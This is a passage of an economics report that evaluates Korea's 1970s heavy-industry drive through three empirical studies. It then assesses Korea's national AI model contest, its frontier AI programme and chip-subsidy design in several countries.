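When South Korea chose which industries to promote in 1973, it could still copy other countries. Its Heavy and Chemical Industry (HCI) drive borrowed parts of Japan's economic plan for 1958 to 1968. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko 2021) reports that between 1973 and 1979 the chosen industries' share of manufacturing output rose from 40 to 56 per cent, and their share of exports from 13 to 37 per cent.

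Those figures do not prove that the policy worked, because Korea might have moved from clothing to machinery anyway as its wages rose. For decades, economists debated the policy's effect mainly using case histories and broad statistics. Three recent studies test it more directly, using newly digitised factory surveys and loan contracts.

### What the drive consisted of

Before 1973, the government offered export incentives to nearly all industries on the same terms. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes the heavy and chemical industry drive as a break with that approach, because support now depended on what a firm made. Policy loans, which also went to farming and infrastructure, made up half of all domestic credit. Their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below those on comparable loans, and borrowers had longer to repay.

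Firms in the chosen industries could also pick one of three tax breaks: a five-year tax holiday, a credit worth 8 per cent of their spending on machinery, or a special depreciation allowance. Key industries were exempt from about 80 per cent of the duties on their imports. Protection against foreign competitors mattered less than the drive's reputation suggests. The car market was closed, but on average the targeted industries had less protection than the others.

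The government also built factory sites. In 1974 it put 100 billion won (about $247 million) into a corporation that could take land and borrow abroad, according to Kim, Lee and Shin's *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021). The corporation developed nine industrial complexes, mostly in remote rural areas of the south and east.

The largest firms gained most from foreign loans. Korean firms needed the state's permission to borrow abroad, and the state guaranteed the loans of firms it approved. Choi and Levchenko found 369 such contracts for manufacturers between 1973 and 1979, worth $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17 per cent of Korea's output in 1972. The loans' average interest rate was 9 per cent while American prices were rising by about 8 per cent a year, so they cost roughly 1 per cent in real terms. Informal lenders in Korea charged 30 to 40 per cent, while Korean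 inflation averaged 14.5 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the firms in the data ever received a guaranteed loan.

The drive ended abruptly after Park's assassination in October 1979. His successors abolished the special loan rates, and the tax advantage was gone by 1982. The timing makes the drive's effects easier for economists to estimate, because American troop withdrawals prompted it and the assassination ended it, so neither date depended on how well Korean steelworks or shipyards were doing.

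### How economists separate the policy from everything else

All three studies use versions of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that received a policy with the change over the same years in a group that did not.

Suppose the government supports steel but not clothing, and steel output rises from 100 to 400 while clothing output rises from 100 to 200. Better schools, a cheaper currency and growing world trade would have raised steel output even without that support. If they would have doubled it, as they doubled clothing output, steel would have reached 200 anyway and the policy added the other 200.

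The calculation assumes that steel and clothing would have grown at the same rate without the policy. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two grew at the same rate before the policy. The method also cancels out whatever helped both groups equally, so it can show that the drive made steel grow faster than clothing, but not how much of Korea's total growth the drive caused.

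### What happened to the targeted industries

Lane compared the industries named in the drive's laws with the rest of manufacturing, using 1972 as the baseline. One dataset covers 278 narrowly defined industries from 1970, and the other covers 88 broader ones from 1967. The named industries and the rest grew at similar rates before 1973. The table gives the average gap that opened afterwards.

| Targeted industries compared with others, after 1973 | 278 industries, 1970–1986 | 88 industries, 1967–1986 |
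|---|---|---|
| Output | 128% higher | 77% higher |
| Investment | 81% higher | 25% higher (uncertain) |
| Employment | 64% higher | 31% higher (uncertain) |
| Output per worker | 17% higher | 17% higher |
| Prices | 10% lower | 11% lower |

Output and investment kept growing in the other industries, so the gap did not come from depriving them of capital. The results for output per worker and prices barely change with the data Lane used, but the estimates of size vary a good deal.

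Exports followed more slowly. Lane measured whether a product made up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's, a common sign that a country has an advantage in making it. Before 1973, the average targeted product's share of Korea's exports was only 0.4 times its share of world exports. The drive raised the chance that a targeted product would exceed its world share by about 11 percentage points, mostly after 1979. The same industries in other countries did not make similar gains, so a worldwide boom in heavy industry is an unlikely explanation.

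Industries that bought steel, chemicals and similar inputs from the targeted sectors also did better. Their production was about 4.4 per cent higher for each additional percentage point of these inputs as a share of output. Because the comparison group includes these buyers, the table probably understates the drive's effect slightly. Firms that supplied the targeted industries gained little, perhaps because the planners had chosen industries near the start of the production chain.

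Planners may have chosen industries that were about to take off anyway. Lane answers that foreign lenders thought the opposite. In 1969 the World Bank helped to block a Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". This is useful evidence, but Korea's planners had studied Japan closely and may have known more than the lenders did. The evidence that targeted and other industries grew similarly before 1973 also covers only five years in the broader data and two in the detailed data.

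### What happened to the firms that borrowed

An industry can grow because its existing firms improve or because new ones enter. To follow individual firms, Choi and Levchenko collected the loan contracts from Korea's national archives and matched them to company accounts for 1970 to 2012.

Officials may have lent to firms that were going to grow anyway, so simply comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would mislead. Choi and Levchenko instead used whether a firm was in a chosen industry and whether it was in one of nine chosen south-eastern regions, neither of which it could easily change after 1973. They measured how much faster the chosen industries grew in those regions than elsewhere, and subtracted the same gap for other industries. They left out firms that entered after the drive began, since ambitious newcomers might have moved to the favoured regions.

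On the most cautious estimate, doubling a firm's guaranteed credit added 5.5 percentage points to its total sales growth between about 1973 and 1982. It added another 8.3 points between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, or 0.3 points a year, long after the firm had repaid the typical six-year loan. These gains did not come from higher margins. By the early 1980s, borrowers had more buildings and machinery but were no more productive and did not export significantly more. By 2010 they were doing better on both productivity and exports.

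The long-run effect is persistent but not large in any single year. Choi and Levchenko found no sign that the favoured firms were already growing faster between 1970 and 1973. But when they ran this check with the same method as their main estimates, the margin of error was so wide that the check could hardly have detected a difference, which weakens the evidence for the long-run effect.

### How much richer the drive made Korea

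Comparisons between firms cannot show whether the country gained, because the borrowers may have taken customers and workers from other firms. Choi and Levchenko therefore used their company data to build a model of the Korean economy, then simulated it without the subsidies. In the model, firms cannot borrow enough to reach an efficient size, and firms that produce more in the first decade become more productive later.

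Without the loans, Koreans' welfare would have been 3.9 per cent lower if the productivity gains were permanent, and 2.6 per cent lower if they lasted only one further decade. When Choi and Levchenko repeated the calculation on resampled data, the answers ranged from zero to 8 per cent. An earlier version put the gain at 22 to 31 per cent, according to *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper. Such a large drop between versions suggests that the result depends heavily on how Choi and Levchenko build the model.

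The current estimate is also small beside Korea's growth. The welfare figures, which combine the drive years with a weighted future, imply that without the drive consumption would have been about 1 per cent lower during those years and 1.8 per cent lower afterwards. Output per person was growing by nearly 7 per cent a year, so the later gain equals about three months' growth.

That comparison is a little unfair to industrial policy, because the model covers only the foreign loans and omits the domestic loans, the tax breaks and the export credit of the 1960s. It also omits learning between firms, which would make the gain considerably larger. But it assumes that every manufacturer wanted to borrow more than it could, which nearly guarantees that cheap loans help. Even if the true gain were several times larger, most of Korea's growth would still need another explanation, and the boom had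 begun a decade before the drive.

The model's results are more favourable to Korea's choice of industries. Choi and Levchenko simulated a subsidy worth 1 per cent of national output for each of nine manufacturing sectors in turn. The four sectors that Korea had promoted all produced larger gains than the other five, because more of the economy used their products. Governments make a similar case for chips and AI, but it assumes that other domestic firms will use the home-made product. Firms that prefer a foreign AI model gain nothing from the national one.

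### Why better plants did not make a better industry

Kim, Lee and Shin used a survey of every Korean factory with at least five workers from 1967 to 1987. They compared targeted industries in the three provinces that had new industrial complexes with other industries in other provinces. Output, employment and output per worker all grew faster in the targeted group, as Lane also found.

They then measured total factor productivity, which accounts for machines and buildings as well as workers. It grew faster at the average targeted plant than at plants elsewhere, but this advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to plants that produced more.

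A hypothetical industry with two plants shows how this can happen. The better plant produces 12 units per bundle of labour and machinery, and the weaker one produces 8. The better plant starts with 80 per cent of the bundles, so the industry averages 11.2 units. Both plants then become 10 per cent more productive, reaching 13.2 and 8.8 units. But cheap loans help the weaker plant expand until it has 45 per cent of the bundles, which cancels out the improvement and leaves the industry's average at 11.2.

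Kim and colleagues think something similar happened in Korea. The largest tenth of targeted plants produced 65 per cent of the group's value added in 1968 and 93 per cent in 1978, while the equivalent share in the rest of manufacturing stayed at about 82 per cent. Returns to labour and capital also became more uneven across the targeted plants, which suggests that some had too much of both and others too little. Concentration would have been harmless if the best plants had grown most. If this misallocation had worsened only as much as it did elsewhere, the targeted group's productivity in 1980 would have been about 40 per cent higher.

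The 40 per cent figure may be too high. Reliable data on plants' capital exist only for 1968 and from 1978 on, and a large factory that opened in 1977 might still have been half empty in 1980. New plants did account for about three-quarters of the unevenness in the targeted group. The misallocation eased after 1979, though it stayed above its earlier level. The new government may have corrected mistakes, partly by forcing firms to merge, or the new factories may have filled up. The survey does not identify owners, so Kim and colleagues could not confirm their suspicion that the chaebol steered money to their own weaker businesses.

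### How far the three studies agree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Workers with more machinery produce more, so output per worker can rise in an industry that uses its resources no better than before. Choi and Levchenko followed firms that existed before the drive, while most of the misallocation that Kim and colleagues found was among newer plants. The borrowers showed no productivity gain by the early 1980s but did by about 2010, so the factory survey, which ends in 1987, may have missed some of their gains.

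The studies still disagree about productivity. Lane found that total factor productivity in the targeted industries rose slightly above that of other industries after 1979, while Kim and colleagues found no gain. They grouped the industries differently, and Kim and colleagues also left out chemicals, oil refining and cement because the state had supported them before 1973. But both found at most a modest gain. Lane estimates that targeted plants in the 1980s were at most 6 per cent more productive than others. The drive mainly moved capital and workers into heavy industry, which fits Young's finding that growth in the whole economy came more from extra resources than from using them better.

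### What producers learned by producing

Learning by doing means that a producer's costs fall as its total past output grows. It is the main reason to expect a temporary subsidy to have lasting effects, and in Choi and Levchenko's model it accounts for 60 to 75 per cent of the drive's benefit.

They infer the strength of learning from the sales figures. Credit raised sales about 1.4 times as much in the decades after the drive as during it, and they attribute the later effect to learning. They estimate that a firm that doubles its early output later becomes about 39 per cent more productive than it otherwise would have been. This estimate depends on how readily buyers switch between firms, for which they borrow a standard value. A higher value would imply weaker learning and a smaller gain from the drive.

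Evidence from chipmaking suggests the estimate is reasonable. Choi and Levchenko cite research on American and Japanese semiconductor firms that implies a productivity gain of 23 to 41 per cent for each doubling of output. Estimates for wartime American shipyards are similar, and those for car assembly are at the low end of that range. The studies cover different periods and industries, so the match is only rough.

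Lane tested for learning more directly, using factory costs. After controlling for machinery and materials per worker, a doubling of cumulative output was associated with unit costs about 9 per cent lower in targeted industries and 7 per cent lower in others. Without those controls, unit costs did not fall as cumulative output grew, so Lane treats the result as suggestive.

The infant-industry argument relies on knowledge spreading to rivals. In plant-level data from after 1979, a targeted plant's unit costs fell by about 5 per cent when it doubled its own cumulative output, but by less than 1 per cent when its whole industry did. On this evidence, Korean plants learned mostly from their own production, so spillovers were a weak reason to subsidise them. The stronger justification for Korea's loans is that its firms could not borrow enough, which was plainly true when informal lenders charged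 30 per cent or more.

That justification is weaker for governments today, at least in countries where promising AI and chip firms can raise private capital. AI firms have something closer to the opposite problem, because methods spread quickly through papers and distillation, and a firm may keep too little of the benefit of what it learns. But much of that benefit goes to developers in other countries.

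### Money or conditions

None of the three studies can test whether discipline made the loans work. Like Amsden, they have no group of Korean firms that received the same support without conditions. Where the government lent money and set conditions together, comparing borrowers with other firms measures their combined effect. The archive also holds only approved foreign loans, so it does not show which firms officials turned down or why.

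The indirect evidence suggests that discipline during the drive was loose. Kim and colleagues found that the distribution of money across plants got worse, whereas strict officials should have moved it towards the most productive ones. Choi and Levchenko also estimated a larger effect from loans when they removed the influence of officials' choice of individual firms. This may be because officials lent to firms with weaker prospects than their neighbours, though errors in the data could produce the same pattern.

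Lane attributes the results of Korea's heavy-industry drive to causes such as credit for investment, access to imported inputs and a choice of industries where firms improve with experience. He adds that success probably depended on capable officials, which he did not test. Discipline, meaning the conditions attached to state support, could still have worked on whole industries. The government wanted heavy industry to provide half of Korea's exports by 1980, and heavy industry passed that share by 1983. Officials might have pushed shipbuilders to export without caring which shipyard was the most efficient. For now, the quantitative evidence supports lending to firms that cannot otherwise borrow, while the case for attaching conditions rests on histories such as Amsden's.

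### What a review after three years would have found

Sales, investment and factory space responded to the drive within a few years, but exports and productivity took much longer. A review in 1976 would have shown a great deal of new capacity and little sign that Korea was getting better at using it.

The drive looked even worse by 1980, when the economy shrank for the first time since the Korean War. Lee writes in *Industrial Policy*, a short article on the plant study, that the new government blamed Park's policies for the crisis. The government dismantled the drive just before most of the measurable benefits arrived.

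In its third year, a failing programme looks much like one that will succeed, with new buildings, heavy spending and no productivity gain, so governments now paying for chip plants and AI models could be patient with a failure. Officials can look for earlier signs by checking whether a plant's unit costs are falling as its output accumulates, which for a chip plant largely means whether the share of usable chips is rising. They can also check whether the money is going to the most productive firms. In Korea, the money was already badly distributed by 1978, the first year after 1968 for which the data allow a test.

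Waiting for a delayed benefit is harder to justify for AI models, which go out of date far sooner than a shipyard's docks or its welders' skills. If an AI programme has a delayed benefit like Korea's, it will have to come from the engineers it trained. An early review could at least count how many of them still work in the country.

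## Can a contest between AI models do the work of export markets?

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a national AI foundation model project that tests rival teams every six or seven months and drops the weakest. It has what World Bank economists thought a good contest needs: a valuable reward, announced rules and a referee. But Korea's exporters had to satisfy foreign buyers, while the AI teams have to satisfy judges the ministry appoints.

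The ministry began with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It gave them data and access to AI processors, and planned three evaluations to select the two teams it would support until the end of 2027. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the aim was a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the leading foreign ones. The ministry counted only models from the previous six months as leading, so the target rose with each important American or Chinese release.

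By the second half of 2026 each remaining team had about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors. According to An Se-jun (2026) in *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*, a ministry official put six months' rent for each team's processors at 40 billion won (about $30 million). That is about twice what Motif, a start-up that joined the contest later, spent on all the computing for its Motif 3 model. SK Telecom and LG belong to two of Korea's largest chaebol and could pay for that much computing themselves, so the public status of being a national AI team may matter more to them than the processors.

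### Round one

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) counted for 40 points, the opinions of ten outside experts for 35 and those of 49 professional users for 25. LG AI Research led or tied for the lead in every part, and its published scores add up to 90.2. NC AI came last and lost its place in the contest.

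The ministry had planned to drop one team, but it also dropped Naver Cloud, which had scored well enough to stay. The ministry's rules required an independent model, one developed in Korea from the design through to the main training. Fine-tuning a foreign model, which means training it further for a new purpose, did not count. A team could borrow a published design, but it had to train the weights, the numbers a model learns, from scratch. Naver had used weights from the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, for its encoder, the part that turns images into a form the rest of the model can process. Naver replied that the encoder was a standard, replaceable component and that it had built the core of the model itself.

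The ministry then invited applications for one of the two empty places. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to try again, and so did Kakao, which had failed to win a place in 2025. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) gives several reasons for the reluctance: another defeat could damage a company's reputation, the surviving teams had a head start of several months, and taking part would tie up engineers. Motif took the place in February.

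As Chibber argued about the 1960s, a threat to withdraw support works only on firms that want the support. Naver and Kakao have their own customers and revenue, so the ministry could embarrass them but not make them compete. The threat works better on start-ups, which rarely get to use advanced processors at public expense.

### Round two

In August 2026 the ministry kept the weights of 40, 35 and 25 but changed the tests behind them. It took 25 of the 40 benchmark points from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private company compiles from several tests to rank models worldwide. The other 15 came from a Korean public agency's tests of mathematics, knowledge, Korean and other skills. The ministry also added a panel of ordinary citizens.

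The ministry eliminated Motif 3 even though it scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. That score put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026).

Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *Detailed Second-Round Scores Published*, gives the leader and the average for each part.

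| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean public benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Upstage, which advanced, led in none of the five parts.

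Benchmarks carried the most points, but a category can change a ranking only if the teams' scores in it differ. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on the experts' marks and 5 on the users' marks. The users' marks therefore separated the teams most, although they carried the fewest points, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) concludes that they decided the result. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that no single category was decisive and that the public panel did not affect who went through. If he is right, the marks of 59 experts and start-up heads outweighed Motif's lead on the benchmarks.

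The ministry's method of converting the index into points also hurt Motif. It appears to have awarded a quarter of a point for each point on the index. The best model in the world then scored 63, so a team matching it would have earned only about 16 of the 25 points. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of about 4 points in the contest. If the ministry had given full marks for matching the world's best model, Motif would have led LG by more than 6. The ministry did not publish the teams' totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether that would have saved Motif.

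No team was close to the original target, which Money Today calculates required a score of at least 57 on the index. Motif scored about three-quarters as high as the leading model, and LG about half as high.

The ministry had reasons to look beyond the index. A model can do well on tests and still be awkward or expensive to use, and the companies had agreed to the criteria beforehand. Ryu said Motif was rated lower than the others on usability. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments, LG for reliability and risk management, and Upstage for its work with the Korean portal Daum and the chip designer FuriosaAI.

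According to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores, the experts' reasoning and whether the users had known which company's model they were testing. It did not ask to be reinstated. The ministry dismissed the objection on 11 September and said it would explain its reasons later.

### How the ministry differs from a foreign buyer

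In the 1960s Korean officials kept raising the amount a firm had to export to keep its import licence, but they always measured exports in dollars. The AI contest has changed both the standard and how it is measured. Round one used 13 international benchmarks chosen for the contest, plus five more based on the foreign model that each team hoped to match. Round two replaced these benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis index. The ministry also raised the weight of usability in the experts' marks from 10 points to 15. Round three began in September 2026, and in early October officials were still discussing its criteria with the three remaining teams.

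Ryu defended these changes in an interview with Lee Na-yeon (2026), *National Model Project Will Run to the End*. AI changes so quickly, he argued, that the contest had always been aimed at a "moving target". The ministry planned to ask each company to sign a statement confirming that it understood the new criteria. Ryu has a good case for updating the tests, because a benchmark on which every model does well cannot separate them. But a team that does not yet know the criteria cannot work towards them, and officials who rewrite them between rounds can favour a company without meaning to. (Whether the officials are independent of the contestants is another matter.)

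A buyer also tests a product in a way that is hard to prepare for, and stops ordering it if it is bad. A model can keep its place on an index even if nobody uses it, and developers can train it on questions like those in a known benchmark, a practice called benchmaxing. After complaints about benchmaxing in the second round, the ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or of overfitting to its tests. That is reassuring about the second round, but developers still have an incentive to train for the benchmarks.

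The Korean experts interviewed in *How Should Round Three Work?* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) mostly wanted the ministry to use a wider range of tests. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use a global index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the score. He thinks a higher weight would mean spending the national budget to do well on a foreign leaderboard. But the index's foreign origin is also its main advantage, because Korean companies cannot easily lobby the people who compile it. The index also came closer than any other part of the evaluation to a foreign buyer's judgement. The parts that Korean judges scored gave some credit for domestic customers and partners, which large companies can acquire more easily than start-ups.

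Lee Seung-hyun's better proposal is to replace impressions of usability with measurements that others can repeat, such as how quickly a model responds, what it costs to run and how well it works with other software. Foreign customers care about all of these. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, also wants the ministry to record which version of a model the judges used and with what interface, since a good website can make a mediocre model seem better than it is.

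An exporter that loses an order cannot appeal, but it can look for another customer. Motif, by contrast, had to appeal to the ministry that had rejected it. Its elimination was also national news, and Ryu later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it removed. Motif still found other work in Korea, joining a consortium led by the telecoms company KT to provide a free public AI service.

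In April 2025 India chose the start-up Sarvam from 67 proposals, promised it 4,096 Nvidia processors for six months, and later added other developers. Judging plans instead of finished models let India avoid public eliminations, but without scheduled rounds, officials have no set time when they must decide whether a developer still deserves support.

### The independence rule as local content

Export discipline is a test of what a firm sells, and largely ignores where its inputs come from. Korean exporters were free to use imported materials and foreign engine designs. A local-content rule requires a firm to make or buy part of its product at home, even if a foreign part would be better or cheaper. The independence rule is closer to a local-content rule. It removed Naver because of where one component came from, although Naver's team had placed in the top four on the combined results of benchmarks,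 expert evaluation and user evaluation.

The rule about a model's origin does address a problem that did not arise with Korea's shirt makers. A team can download a strong open-weight model for free, fine-tune it and enter it in a contest. The team might score well without learning how to train a model, which is much of what the ministry is paying for. Without the rule, the cheapest way to win might be to fine-tune a Chinese model.

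This argument for the rule is strongest against a team that has borrowed a whole model. Naver had been training its own large language models since 2021 and borrowed only an encoder. The ministry also argued that Korea must be able to develop and control its models in any situation. But downloaded weights keep working whatever a foreign government does, as long as the licence allows their use, so Naver's encoder posed little risk to that control. A cap on the share of borrowed parts, or a requirement that teams show they could replace them, would have protected learning without excluding one of the country's most experienced developers.

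The rule also does not apply to hardware, although Korea would find its American processors much harder to replace than an encoder.

The ministry has since used the same definition to reserve part of the home market. Its AI for All project is meant to give everyone in Korea a free chatbot and other AI tools. In August the ministry chose three consortiums, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to provide them (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Under the quotas described in *Six Bidders for "AI for All"* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), at least 50 per cent of the models in each service must be Korean models that meet the independence standard. At least 30 per cent must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 per cent may be foreign.

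These are ordinary local-content quotas. They may still help, because developers will learn from millions of users, as Korean carmakers learned from a protected home market before they exported. The government budgeted 250 billion won for the service in 2027, which officials think is enough for ten million users a day (Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI*). But people will use a free service even if it is only adequate, so high usage will be weak evidence that the models could compete abroad.

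### What foreign customers test

Korea's memory makers already face a demanding foreign test in AI. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Nvidia, the largest buyer, checks samples from each supplier for speed, heat and power use before it places large orders, a process called qualification. SK Hynix began supplying Nvidia with the HBM3 generation in 2022. Samsung, long the world's largest memory maker, then struggled for more than a year to qualify its version of the next generation, HBM3E, reportedly because of heat and power consumption. It reportedly passed with its most advanced HBM3E in September 2025. That year, SK Hynix earned a larger operating profit than all of Samsung Electronics for the first time.

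Nvidia's rejection of Samsung's chips was credible partly because Nvidia had good reason to want them to pass. A second large supplier would have lowered the prices Nvidia paid and eased a shortage. The Korean ministry lost much less by rejecting Motif. Samsung also knew what it had to fix, and could keep submitting improved chips until one passed.

Qualification would suit only firms that are already near the frontier. Memory makers took decades to get there, and TSMC would have failed such a test in its early years. A single dominant buyer can also impose its own needs on a whole industry.

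For AI model developers, the nearest equivalent to export sales is revenue from abroad. MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers that have copied the leaders at low cost, earned about 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. Foreign customers can compare several models in an afternoon and switch easily, so their payments are good evidence that a model is worth its price.

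Subsidised computing can distort this figure, much as a protected home market distorted Korea's export figures. Suppose a developer sells $10 million of access to its model abroad and spends $8 million on computing and $4 million on everything else. It loses $2 million. If the government supplies half the computing for free, the developer reports a $2 million profit, although its model is no better. Officials can correct for this by counting the free computing as an expense at its market price.

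Download counts are easier to collect but less informative. Downloads are free, and automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times, while a hospital may download a model once and use it for years. In May 2025 critics in India mocked Sarvam because a model it had built on a French one drew only about two dozen downloads in its first two days, which was too soon to judge it. Paid use on foreign hosting services would be a better measure for open-weight models such as Motif 3, because those services offer many models side by side and customers pay for the ones they use.

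Korea's AI teams may have little foreign revenue to measure yet, a difficulty its new shipyards also had in the 1970s. The AI ministry could give paid foreign use a small weight at first and increase it each round, on a schedule announced in advance.

### The frontier programme

The ministry has instead begun a second, much larger programme. Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, and Ryu says companies and experts who talked to the ministry over the next two months agreed that competition had moved to a different scale. In August Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, publicly questioned whether a contest designed well over a year earlier still made sense. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and that what Korea lacked was a strategy.

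The new programme is due to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, nearly forty times the value of the processors the three remaining teams are sharing this half-year. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 3.9 trillion won will go on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and the rest on training data. The state will buy shares instead of making grants, so that the public receives part of any profit. Companies must also raise matching private money.

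Ryu does not think Korea can equal the richest American companies. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *Government to Open 4.7 Trillion Won "Frontier AI" Call in December* that the ministry now aims to match the best Chinese open models. Ryu called the old figure of 95 per cent vague. The new aim is easier to check, because officials can run the Chinese models themselves. If the programme meets this aim and the Chinese developers keep pace, Korea would be about three months behind the leading closed models on Raschka's measure.

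The change has made the original contest less valuable to the teams still in it. The ministry will choose two finalists in February and promises them support through 2027, but neither will automatically join the frontier programme, and officials have not decided whether to give them any preference. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to prefer the frontier model once it exists (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A firm is less likely to invest heavily in a contest if it thinks the government may offer a better prize elsewhere before the contest ends.

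Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two finalists. *Frontier AI Was Not the President's Order* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports that the minister switched to an open call because each finalist would have received at least 10,000 processors instead of about 1,000, which might have looked like favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, still feared that a single company would gain a monopoly and that the government would press businesses to supply the plan's 11 trillion won of private money.

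On 2 December parliament approved the 2027 budget, with 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and training people to build a top-tier model (Kim Dong-won (2026), *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into AI*). The two main parties also agreed to create the fund through which the state will invest, and cut the share of its spending plan that the government may change by itself from 30 to 20 per cent (Park Yoon-ho (2026), *Parties Agree 825 Trillion Won Budget*). The ministry had said it would open the call for applicants as soon as the budget passed. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wants the government to be the first customer for Korean AI services, so that start-ups can show other buyers a record of deliveries. That would help an unknown company get started, but it would again leave officials judging products their own colleagues had bought.

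Private investors could provide a more independent judgement, because they lose money if they are wrong. But their decision to invest is informative only if they are free to refuse, and large Korean companies that need government licences and contracts may not feel able to. Philips's investment in TSMC was a stronger endorsement, because a foreign company could easily have put its money elsewhere.

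## Do chip programmes withdraw money from firms that fail?

A private investor who loses faith in a company can sell its shares, but a government funding its country's only advanced chip plant has no other domestic plant to fund instead. South Korea's science ministry could drop Motif from its AI contest with little loss, because Motif's engineers and model stayed in the country and three other teams continued. A half-built chip plant is useless until somebody finishes it, and if the government abandons it, voters in that district lose jobs.

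In the late 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that loss-making state firms in socialist Hungary rarely closed, because the government covered their losses with grants, tax relief, easier credit or higher prices. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to live on what it can earn and borrow, and closes if it cannot. Kornai thought much of the harm came from the expectation of rescue, because managers who count on help have less reason to control costs. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed that a lender can end up rescuing a failing borrower even without political pressure, because it has already spent so much.

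### What it costs to stop

Suppose a government pays the whole $10 billion cost of a chip plant that it expects to be worth $12 billion. After spending $5 billion, it learns that the finished plant will be worth only $7 billion. It would not have started the plant had it known this, but finishing now costs $5 billion and yields $7 billion, a gain of $2 billion, while stopping and selling the machines recovers perhaps $1 billion. The company knows that the government does better to finish.

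If the finished plant will be worth only $4 billion, finishing it loses $1 billion, and stopping is $2 billion better. But if ministers would pay $3 billion to save the jobs and keep the country's only supplier, they will still finish it. On these figures, they will finish any plant worth more than $3 billion, even though it costs $10 billion to build.

A threat to stop funding a plant is more credible if problems emerge early. When only $1 billion has been spent, finishing a $7 billion plant costs another $9 billion, and few people work there yet. A second supplier also helps, because closing one plant then does less harm. Korea's export loans almost entirely avoided the difficulty of withdrawing money, since each lasted about four months and a bank could refuse the next one with little loss. When larger Korean firms failed, the government often kept the factories and replaced the owners.

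The four programmes below pay companies at different points. The sums are not directly comparable, because some are grants and others buy shares.

| Programme | Public money | When a company is paid | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CHIPS Act manufacturing grants | $31.7 billion for 24 companies | After it completes an agreed stage of the project | American technology companies; for Intel, mostly Intel itself |
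| Japan, Rapidus | 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion) | Year by year, after a review of its plans | No volume customer by mid-2026 |
| China, national chip fund | About 690 billion yuan (just under $100 billion) | When the fund buys its shares | Mostly Chinese companies |
| India, phone incentives | Up to about $5 billion | After its sales rise above a base year | Consumers in India and abroad |

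### American milestones

Under the CHIPS Act, the US Department of Commerce reimburses companies for completed work. Each contract sets milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. As GAO explains, a company that misses a milestone's expected date loses nothing. If it misses a later due date, it forfeits the payment for that milestone. If it has not finished the whole project by a third date, Commerce may reclaim what it has already paid.

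By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the due dates and about half by the expected dates. Commerce had paid them about $5.2 billion, excluding Intel, which has different terms. Nine of the 125 unfinished milestones were past their expected dates.

This is a respectable record, though Commerce can move the deadlines. One company agreed to a two-year delay on two projects so that it could add another elsewhere that would start production sooner. Commerce has also given little attention to recovering money. MeriTalk's *watchdog urges stronger fraud controls for chips program* reports that Commerce never assessed whether the programme needed audits to find overpayments.

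The milestones set for American chipmakers resemble Korea's rule of rewarding measured results, but the result is usually a working plant. Korean exporters had to find a foreign buyer before they could borrow, while an American chipmaker can meet its output target with chips that few customers want.

No manufacturer appears to have lost an award for poor results. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026. Political pressure to cut spending even led to a larger award. In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to scrap the act, and the commerce secretary later suggested that grants should cover 4 per cent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and the memory maker Micron met the 4 per cent limit by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275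 million.

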